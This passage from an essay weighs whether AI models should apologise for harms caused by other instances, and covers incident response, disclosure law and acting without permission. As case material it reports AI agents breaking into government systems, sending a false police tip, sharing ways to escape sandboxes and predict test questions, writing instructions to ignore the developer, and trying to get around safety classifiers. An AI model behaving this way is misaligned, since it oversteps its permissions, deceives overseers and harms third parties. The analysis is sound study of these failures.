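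*VirtualCrime* (2026), which tests models in simulated crimes, has a scoring scheme that would work for measuring acknowledgement. It sorts answers about a model's alleged actions into acknowledgement, partial acknowledgement, denial and declining to answer. It also records whether the model described the actions as its own decision or as a user's instruction. The new experiment would need a score for excuses, meaning attempts to play down the harm or shift blame in ways the log doesn't support. It could measure repair by scoring whether the variant offered help it was able to give and whether it accepted retraining to remove the fault.

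The team would need to check what else a variant apologises for. If it apologised just as readily for an unrelated model's tip, it would have learned to apologise, not to identify with its copies. If it apologised when the log showed that nobody had sent a tip, its confessions would be unreliable. The team should also vary the wording. In *ABHBench* (2026), models had to decide whether an android should shoot, and rewriting the scenarios in the third person changed their decisions, in different directions for different models. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) found that models predicted rates of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. A variant that identified with the sender might therefore be more likely to play down the risk of another false tip.

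The samples would have to be larger than Hao and Ho's, which were mostly 64 responses per model for each of these decisions. At that size, if a behaviour occurs about half the time, a ten-percentage-point difference between two variants of one model could easily be chance. With 400 responses per variant, it probably wouldn't be. Training each variant several times would also show whether the results depended on the random seed.

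That experiment would show whether identifying with copies makes a model own their harms, and a second could test the reverse. The team would train three groups of new copies of the original models, each to answer for harms in a different way: "I did this", "a model with my weights did this", or "another model did this, and I can help you deal with it". If only the first group became keener on copying themselves, developers could safely use either of the other responses. If all three did, the problem would lie in training models to answer for one another at all. If the third group acknowledged and repaired harm as well as the first, developers would have little reason to teach a model that its copies are itself.

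Developers would be unwise to guess the results of this training. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) asked machine-learning researchers to look at sets of training data and predict what behaviour each would cause. The researchers were right 63% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing and 86% for a leading AI model. Ye and colleagues also mention that ordinary-looking examples of business skills in Claude Opus 4.7's training data made the model more dishonest, which Anthropic discovered only after releasing it.

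## Whether an apology from a model helps the people harmed

Even if a developer could safely train a model to apologise for its copies, the apology might do little for the people harmed. They may want the facts, compensation or a change in how the company works, and a model can provide only some of these.

### What a full apology contains

Magnus and colleagues judged chatbot apologies against a list by the philosopher Nick Smith. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the list as the strictest account of what one person's apology to another requires. Smith's *Guidelines for Evaluating Apologies and Remorse in Criminal Contexts* (2017) turns it into questions that judges and other officials can ask about an offender. Five parts of the list matter most for the false tip.

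| Part of the apology | What the detective's Claude can supply | What only Anthropic can supply | What neither can supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed facts | What the company and the press have published, with dates | The logs, and its reasons for running the test that way | Certainty about why the model invented a sighting |
| Blame | A statement of who is to blame or, on the shared-fault view, an admission that it has the same flaw | Acceptance of blame for the test and the delay | Acceptance of blame on the sender's behalf |
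| Regret | Words of regret, perhaps with no feeling behind them | Regret from the staff who ran the test | Remorse on the sender's behalf |
| Reform | Care for the rest of the conversation | Retraining, tighter instructions and faster reporting | A guarantee that no Claude will do it again |
| Redress | Help with checking other tips | Money, staff time and access to records | The 81 days when the police didn't know |

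The last column follows from Smith's point that nobody can do certain parts of an apology on someone else's behalf. A parent can tell a court that their child is sorry, but can't feel the child's guilt or do the child's community service.

Claude can help most by giving the facts. Smith wants an early, specific account of what happened instead of phrases like "I used poor judgment". He also wants offenders to identify each harm separately, so that they don't apologise for a lesser wrong and pass over a greater one. If Claude apologised at length for the invented sighting, the detective could think the apology covered the delay as well.

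Smith prefers to talk about accepting blame, because "accepting responsibility" can mean too many things. A maintenance worker takes responsibility for cleaning up someone else's mess, and a bystander may take responsibility for helping after a natural disaster. A Claude that offers to check the department's other tips takes responsibility in this looser sense, and it should avoid wording that sounds like a confession.

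Smith also warns that innocent people can seem remorseless when they insist on their innocence, and may be punished more harshly for it. Similarly, the detective's Claude may be telling the truth when it says "I didn't send that" and still sound callous. The denial would probably sound better after a plain account of what the other instance did.

### Apologies after a robot's mistake

Kureha (2023), in *On the moral permissibility of robot apologies*, cites several studies in which apologies restored people's trust in machines, but notes that nobody had shown that these apologies also make people more forgiving.

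The timing of an apology can matter. In *Timing Is Key for Robot Trust Repair*, Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2015) had online participants follow a robot through a simulated building. The robot guided some of them badly. An emergency then began, and they had to decide whether to follow it again. An apology or a promise to do better had little effect straight after the mistake, but worked much better when participants were making this decision. This is worrying because the message had not made the robot a better guide.

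Trust is harder to repair after repeated mistakes. In *Three Strikes and You Are Out!* (2023), Esterwood and Robert had 240 people work with a robot that made three mistakes in a virtual warehouse. They compared apologies, denials, explanations and promises, but none fully restored the robot's perceived trustworthiness. A company whose models keep causing incidents should therefore not expect much from a well-written apology, whoever delivers it.

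Whether an apology restores trust also depends on who takes the blame. Kim and Song (2021), in *How Should Intelligent Agents Apologize to Restore Trust?*, gave 193 people stock-market advice from an artificial agent, and the advice turned out to be wrong. An apology that blamed the agent itself restored more trust when the agent seemed humanlike, while blaming an outside cause worked better when it seemed machinelike. The more effective apology therefore depended on how the agent came across, even though that was no evidence of what caused the error.

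Denial can work better than apology between people. In *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (2004), Kim, Ferrin and colleagues had participants judge a job applicant accused of an earlier wrong. Denial restored more trust than apology when the accusation was of dishonesty, but less when it was of incompetence. If evidence of guilt emerged later, though, an applicant who had apologised was trusted more than one who had denied it. Inventing a witness looks more like dishonesty than incompetence, and the logs would show that the detective's instance had sent nothing. This gives some reason to think Claude would lose less trust through a truthful denial than through an unnecessary apology.

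These findings are only a loose guide to the Philadelphia case. In the machine experiments, participants dealt with the same machine that had made the mistake, usually minutes earlier, and they lost little or nothing because of it. None of the experiments had one instance apologise for another. They also measured trust, which isn't always what an injured person needs. If Haiku 4.5 still tends to invent witnesses, an apology that makes the detective trust it more makes things worse.

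### Where the blame goes

Critics of the Grok coverage feared that a chatbot's apology would draw blame away from the company that made it. That can happen only if people are willing to blame a machine, and many are. In *Do People Hold a Humanoid Robot Morally Accountable for the Harm It Causes?* (2012), Kahn, Kanda and colleagues had forty students play a game for a $20 prize. A humanoid robot, Robovie, miscounted their score and wrongly told them they had lost. In interviews afterwards, 65% held Robovie morally accountable to some degree. They blamed it more than they would a vending machine, but less than they would a person.

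The evidence is mixed on whether people blame an AI's maker less when they blame the AI. In *It's the AI's Fault, Not Mine*, Joo (2024) found across three studies that people who saw an AI as having more of a mind blamed it more for moral wrongs, and warned that companies could use AI as a scapegoat. *When Algorithms Fail* (Srinivasan and Sarial-Abi, 2021) reports eight experiments on how consumers react when a brand causes harm. People judged the brand less harshly when an algorithm had made the error than when a person had, but they judged it more harshly when the algorithm seemed more humanlike than when it seemed like a plain machine.

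So giving a model a human name and manner may not protect its maker, and could backfire. These experiments varied the AI's characteristics, not whether it apologised, so they don't show how the Grok letter affected readers' opinions of xAI. A direct test would show people the same incident with an apology from the model, the company, both or neither, and ask how much each was to blame and who should pay.

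In *Algorithmic Transference* (2023), Longoni, Cian and Kyung told people about a mistake in a government service, made by either an algorithm or a person. People were more inclined to expect the same failure from a different algorithm than from a different official. If the detective reasons this way, "that was another instance" will reassure them less than "that was another officer" would. Expecting the same failure is also more reasonable with two instances of Haiku 4.5 than with two unrelated algorithms, because the instances have the same dispositions.

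### The argument against apologising robots

Kureha argues from research of this kind that making a robot apologise is often wrong. Apologising means accepting responsibility, which current robots can't have, so a robot's apology leads people to blame the wrong party and obscures the role of its developers and operators. People then lose the chance to press those who could fix the problem. Frequent robot apologies might also make human ones mean less.

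One of Kureha's examples is an android called Erica, whose designers had it apologise when it failed to recognise what someone said. If the problem continued, Erica could ask the user to speak more clearly. The designers meant the apology to let the robot and the user share responsibility for the breakdown, so that the user would keep talking. In effect, they were relying on people to treat the robot as responsible.

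Kureha doubts the obvious reply that people treat a robot's apology as a kind of fiction, like a film, and don't really believe the robot is to blame. Kureha's reason is that people tend to deny that robots have feelings but are more willing to credit them with self-control and moral understanding. Someone could therefore know that Claude feels no remorse and still hold it partly responsible.

Kureha nevertheless makes exceptions. A robot may apologise when no one behind it has done anything seriously wrong, as when Erica mishears a sentence, and it matters less if the listener doesn't take the apology seriously. Adults also apologise needlessly all the time, and Japan has agencies whose staff apologise for their clients, so it would be unfair to hold robots to a stricter rule. Children are a special case because if a robot hurt a child, apologised and promised to improve, the child might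 trust it even though nobody had repaired it.

Tay, a Microsoft chatbot, is at the other extreme. Users led it into posting hate speech in 2016, and Kureha thinks Microsoft was right to make the apology itself because it had not tested the system well enough. The false tip did less harm than Tay's posts, but it resembles Tay's case more than Erica's because Anthropic's mistakes contributed to it. By Kureha's standard, Claude shouldn't be the only one to apologise for it.

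The argument applies to cases where no human apologises. Kureha says that if the company apologises too, it is unclear why the robot should be involved. That may be right for a physical robot, but the detective may find it much easier to reach Claude than someone at Anthropic. Claude can pass on the company's apology, explain what it covers and say where to send a complaint without apologising for itself.

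### What happened when a hospital system started admitting errors

Hospitals have more experience than AI companies in apologising for harm. Many used to follow a policy of "deny and defend", which meant admitting nothing and leaving the matter to lawyers. In the early 2000s, the University of Michigan Health System instead began to investigate errors, tell patients what it had found and, when its care had been at fault, apologise and offer compensation without waiting for a lawsuit. When it judged that the care had been reasonable, it explained why and defended its staff.

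*Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program* (Kachalia, Kaufman and colleagues, 2010) compared the years before and after the program began.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| New claims per 100,000 patient encounters, monthly average | 7.03 | 4.52 |
| Lawsuits per 100,000 patient encounters, monthly average | 2.13 | 0.75 |
| Median time to resolve a claim | 1.36 years | 0.95 years |

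Claims fell by 36% and lawsuits by 65%, and the system's liability costs also fell. There was no comparison group, and malpractice claims were falling elsewhere in Michigan during part of the period, so the programme may not have caused the whole drop. Still, the figures are some evidence against the fear that admitting errors leads to many more lawsuits.

They are weaker evidence on whether apologies help patients. A patient who doesn't sue may be satisfied or may have given up. The study also can't separate the effect of the apology from the effects of the investigation and the money. The programme is a better example for Anthropic than for Claude, because Michigan's apologies came from an institution that could open its files, change its procedures and pay. The detective's Claude is more like a hospital receptionist who apologises to every patient but has no budget and no access to the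 records.

### OpenAI's apology to Australia

OpenAI's models also acted without authorisation on government websites during internal work, and in that case an executive apologised in person. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal early on June 19, 2026, Australian time. The portal is run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. The agent retrieved some non-public data, but the government said no personal information was involved.

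OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by August 12 and emailed Services Australia on September 10. The email went to an inbox for cybersecurity tips from the public, where no one noticed it for almost 36 hours. OpenAI took up to 54 days to notice what its agent had done and at least 29 more to tell the people affected. Anthropic took 72 days to find the false tip, then nine to report it. The police and Services Australia each waited about 12 weeks to be told.

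The published part of OpenAI's email contains no apology, but it gave the agency facts to check. The model had found a way to make the server carry out instructions without a password, had read some program files and had created a small test file. OpenAI also offered a briefing and supporting evidence. Within five days, the agency's security staff had confirmed that the weakness was real, which an apology without those details would not have helped them do.

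ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the company had taken "way too long" to inform the government, and called the way it had done so unacceptable. An inquiry would also consider whether OpenAI could face criminal charges. The minister responsible for Services Australia, Katy Gallagher, said the government had not been confident that it knew what the agent had done until OpenAI gave officials a technical briefing, 12 days after the email.

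OpenAI published a written apology on September 28. Tilo (2026) reports in *OpenAI apologises to Australia for AI breaches* that the apology came with offers of support for the affected agencies, a taskforce with independent Australian experts, and credits from a $1 billion fund for cyber defence. On October 6, Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, apologised again before a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney. In his opening statement, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), Kwon said that the models had accessed government websites "in ways they were not directed to" and that this "should not have happened".

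By Smith's standards, the apology was good on facts and reform but less clear about blame. "That should not have happened" leaves out who was at fault. Kwon was more direct about the response, saying OpenAI should have handled it better. In Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026), Kwon explained that the company had delayed because it wanted to understand more of the facts first, but had learned that "it is better to inform even with partial information". Pearlman (2026), in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, lists the promised changes, including immediate notification, regular updates, extra monitoring during training and a review of tests going back to November 2025.

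Smith is suspicious of offenders who claim to have disclosed everything and then reveal more under pressure. OpenAI's written apology listed four agencies, and by the time of Bot Mutiny's report the list had grown to include a sixth government site. This is less damaging than it might have been, because the company had already said it would report any further cases it found.

The day after the written apology, Albanese called OpenAI "very constructive and open" and welcomed its engagement. A week later, the inquiry's chair, Jo Briskey, still described the breach as "utterly unacceptable". It's hard to tell how much either apology affected these reactions, since by then OpenAI was also sharing evidence and offering help. Who apologised may also have mattered. Pearlman notes that Altman declined to attend, and that sending someone as senior as Kwon showed the company was serious but attracted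 less attention than sending Altman would have. If people notice which executive apologises, they would probably not have accepted an apology from ChatGPT instead.

At the same hearing, Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, said the company had found no unauthorised access to Australian government systems and would have reported any "within a matter of days or sooner". Anthropic had by then known about the Philadelphia tip for eight days, and it told the police the day after the hearing.

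In the statement that ABC News quoted, the Philadelphia police wanted faster reporting and stronger safeguards, much like the Australian government. Fortune's account of Anthropic's response includes no apology. The police complaint suggests that faster detection would have mattered more to them than an apology, because most of the delay came before Anthropic knew about the tip.

The police also mentioned "grieving families". They haven't said publicly which murder the tip was about, so the victim's relatives may not know it concerned them. Smith thinks an apology should reach the person harmed, unless contact would cause further harm. It might do so here, and the police can judge that better than Anthropic or Claude.

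### Whether an apology could be used in court

Companies often avoid apologising because they fear that a court will treat the apology as an admission of fault. Many places have passed apology laws to reduce this risk, but their protections vary. California's law, from 2000, keeps expressions of sympathy after an accident out of evidence in civil cases, but not admissions of fault. If a driver says "I'm sorry you're hurt, I ran the red light", a court can hear only the second part. British Columbia's Apology Act of 2006 covers apologies on any matter, including ones that admit fault, and courts can't count them as admissions or consider them when deciding who was to blame.

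Pennsylvania's 2013 apology law would not protect Anthropic in Philadelphia, because it applies only to health care providers and similar institutions. It also doesn't cover admissions of negligence or fault.

Laws that protect only expressions of sympathy may not reduce lawsuits. *"Sorry" Is Never Enough* (McMichael, Van Horn and Viscusi, 2019) compares malpractice claims against American doctors before and after states passed apology laws. For doctors who didn't regularly perform surgery, the laws made lawsuits more likely and increased the average payment. They made no substantial difference for surgeons. An apology may alert a patient to an error they hadn't suspected, without offering anything to make up for it. Michigan's hospitals investigated and offered to pay as well as apologising.

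Kwon's apology had a different kind of protection under Australia's Parliamentary Privileges Act of 1987, which generally prevents courts from using what a witness tells a parliamentary committee as evidence against them. The Act doesn't cover Kwon's separate statement to reporters, "I am sorry for what happened", or OpenAI's blog post. New South Wales, where Kwon was speaking, has an apology law that covers even admissions of fault, but only for civil claims, so it would not help if prosecutors brought the criminal charges that Albanese mentioned.

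The law is much less settled on whether a chatbot's own admission could be used against its developer. American courts usually exclude hearsay, which is a statement made outside court and offered as proof of what it says. They make an exception for a party's own statements, including those made by its employees about their work or by someone it authorised to speak on the subject. These rules refer to statements by a "person", so they don't clearly cover a chatbot. A court might still admit the chatbot's statement by treating it as the company's own, much as the tribunal in Moffatt's case treated Air Canada's chatbot as part of its website. It might also decide that a machine's output isn't hearsay at all, and admit the statement if it seems reliable.

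Even then, the admission might not prove much. If the detective's Claude writes, "Anthropic knew its tests were unsafe," Anthropic's lawyers could fairly call this a guess, because the instance has no access to the company's internal messages. The statement "A Claude model sent the tip" is reliable, but Anthropic has already published that. A lawyer for the city would do better to ask for the logs.

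An admission would carry more weight if Anthropic had authorised Claude to handle complaints and given it the relevant records. That authority might also bring the apology under a law like British Columbia's, which protects apologies made "by or on behalf of" a person, though it is uncertain whether that includes a chatbot's. In California, an authorised Claude's admission of fault could become evidence against Anthropic, because no apology law would keep it out. A cautious company there might train its models to express sympathy and avoid the question of fault. The detective would then get a polite reply from Claude that left out what the police most needed to know.

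## Who finds, reports and repairs harms, and what a model can add

The Philadelphia police mainly wanted someone to find the false tip sooner and tell them about it. Software companies call this work incident response, and they follow much the same routine whether a server has crashed or been hacked. Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents are a useful example because Anthropic gave dates for nearly every step, including in its later reports.

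| Step | What it involves | What Anthropic did in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Noticing that something has gone wrong | Began searching old test transcripts on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, and found three incidents by the next day |
| Contain | Stopping it from getting worse | Halted all cybersecurity tests on July 23 |
| Notify | Telling the people affected | Contacted the three organisations and its testing partner on July 27 |
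| Investigate | Working out what happened and why | Gave one explanation on July 30 and a different one on September 9 |
| Repair | Undoing the damage or making up for it | Worked with the organisations it could reach to fix the damage |
| Publish | Telling everyone else | Published its first report on July 30 |
| Prevent | Making a repeat less likely | Announced changes to its tests, monitoring and training on August 31 |

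The steps overlap. Anthropic contacted the organisations long before it understood the incidents. That was the right order, because a company whose passwords have leaked needs to change them whatever the explanation. The two organisations Anthropic reached had not noticed anything.

Repairing a harm can require negotiation. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, its chief executive, Clement Delangue, met OpenAI executives and asked for $100 million worth of computing to build cyber defences. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that he also wanted OpenAI to release details of the attack for others to study. No instance of an OpenAI model could have agreed to either request.

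### Reviews without blame

After a failure, software engineers often write a postmortem, a document that gives the timeline, the causes and the planned fixes. In a blameless postmortem, they assume that the people involved acted sensibly given what they knew, and ask what made the mistake easy to make. Suppose an engineer deletes a live database, thinking it is a test copy. Blaming the engineer for carelessness leads only to a reminder to be careful. A blameless review might find that the two databases had almost the same name and that the delete command didn't ask for confirmation, both of which are easy to fix.

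Aviation has worked this way for much longer. People who expect punishment tend to hide what investigators most need to know, so under international rules, the only purpose of an air accident investigation is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame or liability. In the United States, pilots can also report their own mistakes in confidence to a system that NASA has run since 1976. If a pilot breaks a rule unintentionally and reports it within ten days, the aviation regulator normally waives the penalty.

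People can still be held at fault under these arrangements. Investigators look for causes and don't decide who should pay, but courts can still award damages after a crash. The waiver also doesn't cover crimes or deliberate violations.

An instance has no job to lose, so the argument about candour applies less clearly to models. The other argument for blameless review, that looking for a culprit can end an inquiry too early, still holds. A review of the false tip could record that the instructions didn't rule out submitting forms and that Haiku 4.5 was willing to invent a witness. Anthropic could then fix both problems without first settling whether a model can be at fault.

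Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) includes some changes of this kind. The company now asks outside testers to write "You should not access the internet" in their instructions, not "You do not have internet access". The second sentence is a claim about the environment, and if it is false, the model has a reason to think the real internet is fake. Testers should also check that each exercise has a solution, because models that can't complete a task tend to look for a way around it.

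But a company that accepts all the responsibility still has to examine what is wrong with the model, because a blameless review can miss a cause if it only examines what people did. In a July report, Anthropic cited "blameless postmortem culture" and said it was approaching the fixes as if the responsibility were its alone, which was generous to its testing partner. The report described the incidents as mainly operational failures, but Anthropic later concluded that the models' reasoning had also been a serious problem.

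### Claude's search for its own family's mistakes

Anthropic's first search used AI agents to look through 141,006 test runs. It missed the fourth incident, which dated from January and came to light only when staff were gathering transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models.

According to Anthropic, the much larger second search covered about 481 million transcripts, including training runs, tests unrelated to cybersecurity and the logs of agents working for other agents. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million of them, which Claude then reviewed. A person spending five minutes on each one would need almost 400 years of full-time work.

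Claude models helped look for harm that other Claude models had done, and nobody first had to decide whether the models doing the searching shared any fault. Finding harms may be the most useful thing a model can do about them.

The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. That is encouraging, but four cases are a small test. Even a search that misses one serious incident in five would find all four about 41% of the time (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41, assuming the misses are independent). The result was also weak evidence about smaller harms. Anthropic found the Philadelphia tip on September 28, almost three weeks after publishing the result.

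A reviewer from the same family may also share the blind spots of the model it reviews, and Mythos 5's reasoning had already misled a monitor built on another Claude. Outside investigators provide some protection. METR's agreement with Anthropic gives it an initial eight weeks, access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and permission to hear confidential information from staff.

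According to its alignment blog, OpenAI also uses models to search past ChatGPT conversations, where users' settings allow it, for signs that the user's mood got worse. The models then check whether ChatGPT did something wrong that might have caused the change. This could pick up harms that users never formally report.

### The German wiki

In May 2026, OpenAI's agents began writing to DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that they left roughly 17,000 posts there under more than 3,700 names, including "OpenAIResearcher", and about a thousand more on other sites. The agents had timed tasks that involved looking things up online, and they used the wiki to pass answers to one another. Some tried to work out how the software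 chose its questions so they could predict the next ones. They also shared ways to escape their closed-off computing environments.

A moderator noticed the posts in June and started deleting them, and the agents put up backup pages. On June 21, someone using OpenAI's network in San Francisco began browsing the wiki, and the posts stopped the next day.

OpenAI said nothing publicly until September 5, the day after a group of researchers led by the Nightingale Collective published their findings. It said it had treated the episode as research into misalignment, behaviour that departs from what the developer intended, and that it usually reports such findings in technical publications. It had treated the Hugging Face break-in as a security incident and disclosed it the next day. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* cites a Reuters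 report saying that OpenAI's leadership had known about the episode for weeks and kept quiet while it dealt with Hugging Face.

The distinction between research and security makes sense inside a company, but it made no difference to the moderator, who had thousands of posts to delete. Asking ChatGPT wouldn't have helped much, since an instance in an ordinary conversation would have had no access to what the agents were doing.

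### What OpenAI's reporting process requires

On September 16, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* set out a voluntary reporting process. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Hid Mistakes And Used Credentials Without Permission* (2026), the company admitted that its earlier disclosures had been too ad hoc and said it now aimed to publish before it had investigated everything.

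*OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes OpenAI's disclosure process. Any employee can flag a suspected case, which safety and alignment teams then review. OpenAI publicly reports a case within six business days if it is ready to disclose, or within twelve if it needs a minor investigation. Larger investigations take longer, and OpenAI may publish an initial notice while they continue. An employee who disagrees with the reviewers' decision not to disclose a case can take it to senior leadership.

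These deadlines are short, but complex cases that involve third parties will generally go on the slower track, and security or legal obligations can delay the details further. The wiki incident could easily have gone on that track. The people outside OpenAI with the most reason to want a quick report may therefore wait longest for one.

The process also depends on someone noticing the problem. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, lists several ways the company might learn of an incident, including automated monitoring, employees, support tickets, reporting forms, regulators and the press. A user who complains to ChatGPT hasn't necessarily reported anything to OpenAI, but may think they have if the model replies "Thank you for reporting this".

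### What the law requires

OpenAI's framework names the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) as rules it has to meet. Developers sign the EU code voluntarily to show that they comply with the AI Act. The Next Web lists the code's reporting deadlines for cybersecurity breaches and serious harm, and the code has shorter ones for deaths and for damage to critical infrastructure.

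| Rules | What has happened | Deadline once the developer knows |
|---|---|---|
| EU code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU code | A serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| EU code | A death | 10 days |
| EU code | Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |
| SB 53 | A critical safety incident | 15 days |
| SB 53 | A critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |

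SB 53 defines a critical safety incident narrowly. The definition covers death or injury after someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, or after a developer loses control of a model. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which is roughly a risk that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Finally, it covers a model deceiving its developer to get around safeguards, if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

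The reporting duties fall on developers. In the EU, they apply to providers of the most capable general-purpose models, and in California, to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A business that only builds one of these models into its product has no duty to report under either set of rules, and neither does the model. EU reports go to the AI Office and national authorities. California reports go to the Office of Emergency Services or, when the 24-hour limit applies, to an authority such as the police.

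The Next Web points out that a dormant wiki full of agents' posts doesn't fit the EU categories. The false tip almost certainly falls outside both sets of rules too, since it caused no injury or damage. Even when a developer has to report, neither set requires it to tell the person harmed. Other laws sometimes do, such as those on stolen personal data, but the moderator and the Philadelphia police had to rely on a company choosing to contact them.

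### What an instance can do at each step

Most incidents never reach a regulator. Someone notices that an AI agent has sent the wrong invoices or published a password, opens a new conversation and asks for help. The new instance can help find, report and repair the harm if it has the right access.

Suppose the earlier agent put a company's password in a public code repository. The new instance can search the repository to confirm this and look for other passwords the agent may have exposed. To contain the damage, the user should change the password first, before discussing who was at fault. The instance should tell the user what it has found and what it can't see, such as whether anyone has already used the password. It can save a copy of the logs for whoever investigates.

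The instance can also tell the user where to report the problem, which may be the operator's support form, the developer's security address or both. California also has to provide a way for the public to report serious enough incidents. The instance can draft the report, but should make clear that nobody will receive it until the user sends it.

An instance needs permission to repair a harm, and users can only permit what is theirs to decide. The owner of the repository can let the instance delete the exposed password, but can't let it log in to a stranger's computer to delete a copy.

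The instance has least to offer on prevention, because it can't retrain itself. Some products let it leave notes for later conversations, and a warning such as "check for passwords before publishing" could help. But notes can also pass on bad behaviour. In one incident in Fried and Sabin, an unreleased OpenAI model summarised its own context as it worked, and wrote instructions into the summaries to ignore messages from the developer. OpenAI found 27 affected summaries. Users should be able to read and delete any note a model leaves.

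### Why it should ask first

A model that discovers a harm might write to the victims or start undoing the damage immediately, which would often be admirable in a person. But in many of the incidents that developers disclosed in 2026, the problem was that a model had acted on real systems without being asked. Haiku 4.5 sent the police a form that nobody had asked it to send. During training and testing, OpenAI's models uploaded data to public file-hosting sites without asking the user, and one searched GitHub for exposed access keys. Anthropic found that Claude had exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server and worked around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token. A model trained to fix other instances' mistakes without asking could learn the same habit.

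A well-intentioned instance may also not understand the whole situation. If a ChatGPT agent had read about the wiki and gone to clean it up, the moderator would have had another OpenAI agent editing the site. The agent might also have removed evidence. The researchers reconstructed the deleted posts from the wiki's edit history, and an agent with enough access could have erased that too.

Contacting victims is difficult even for people. Under OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy*, when one of its security engineers finds a flaw in another company's software, a second engineer reviews the notice and a programme manager coordinates contact with that company. OpenAI's email to Services Australia still went to an inbox where nobody saw it for a day and a half. A model instance has no colleague to check its message and may no longer be running when a reply arrives.

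Many instances could also attempt the same repair. If a hundred thousand people asked Claude about the false tip, and one instance in a hundred decided to apologise to the police by email, the department would get a thousand emails, each from an instance that could not know about the others.

A rule against acting without permission needs software to enforce it, because models don't always follow rules. Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, has an automatic mode in which a separate classifier checks each risky action before it happens. Anthropic tested the classifier on its own cybersecurity incidents and found that it would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the internal research model's. Mythos 5 often tried to get around a denial, though only in simple ways. After three denials in a row, Claude Code asks the user what to do.

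### When waiting could cost lives

The best objection to asking first is that some harms happen before anyone replies. The package that Mythos 5 uploaded was online for less than an hour, but 15 systems installed it. A rule requiring an instance to wait for permission could get someone killed if the instance sees another agent deleting a hospital's patient records and nobody answers its messages.

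In May 2025, Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4 sometimes contacted the authorities about apparent wrongdoing in tests that gave it broad powers and told it to act boldly. According to the technology site BGR, Anthropic accepted that such action might be appropriate in theory, but warned that the model could get it wrong if users gave it incomplete or misleading information. Many users were appalled. VentureBeat's *Anthropic faces backlash to Claude 4 Opus behavior that contacts authorities* quoted Ben Hyak, co-founder of an AI monitoring company, who wrote "i will never give this model access to my computer".

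False alarms are a bigger problem for a model than for a passer-by, because real emergencies are a tiny share of its conversations. In a hypothetical example, ten of a model's ten million conversations involve a real emergency that only the model can report. If the model recognises all ten but also sees an emergency in one out of every 10,000 ordinary conversations, it would raise about 1,010 alarms. Only 1% of them would be real, so emergency services would soon start ignoring them.

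Much of what the objection asks for is possible without letting a model act on its own authority. An instance can always stop its own work, warn the user in the first line of its reply and tell them to call an ambulance. A hospital can also authorize its agent in advance to pause any job that deletes patient records and to wake the engineer on call. A paused job is easy to resume if the agent was wrong. The monitoring that Anthropic added in August works similarly. If a model tries to break out of a test, the software blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

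In rare cases, nobody has given permission, nobody answers and the harm is severe. If the model asks first, the harm continues while it waits. That seems worth accepting for now, because Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that real computers were simulated, despite clear evidence that they were not. A model that reasons so badly about its surroundings could also mistake a training exercise for a real emergency.

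### OpenAI's Model Spec on mistakes

An earlier version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, distinguished pursuing the wrong goal from making an execution error (OpenAI, 2025). An assistant pursues the wrong goal if, for example, a user says "clean up my desktop" and it deletes all the files. To avoid this, the Model Spec said, the assistant should consider which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and ask if necessary. In an execution error, the assistant understands the task but gets something wrong, such as the dose of a medicine. The difference matters to anyone investigating a deletion, because a clarifying question would prevent the first kind of mistake but not the second.

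OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, not one its models should pursue autonomously. That counts against a model setting out to help strangers affected by another instance's mistakes.

OpenAI reorganised the Spec on October 29, 2026. According to its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the guidance now follows five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness to human intent is the foundation, and instructions are usually the clearest sign of what people want. On a natural reading, honesty and transparency would require a model that discovers missing files to tell the user, even if the user hasn't noticed, and respect for human agency would mean letting the user choose how to recover them.

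### A user whose files have gone

Suppose Nadia, a freelance translator, has an AI assistant that can read, move and delete files on her laptop. On Monday she tells it to clear out her old drafts. On Tuesday she finds a folder of finished translations missing. She opens a new conversation, writes "You deleted my work" and tells the assistant to get it back.

The new instance could reply: "I'm sorry, that's a horrible thing to find. I can't see Monday's conversation, so I don't know yet what happened. New files can overwrite deleted ones, so it would be safest not to save anything to this laptop for now. May I look at the activity log and your backups? I won't change anything."

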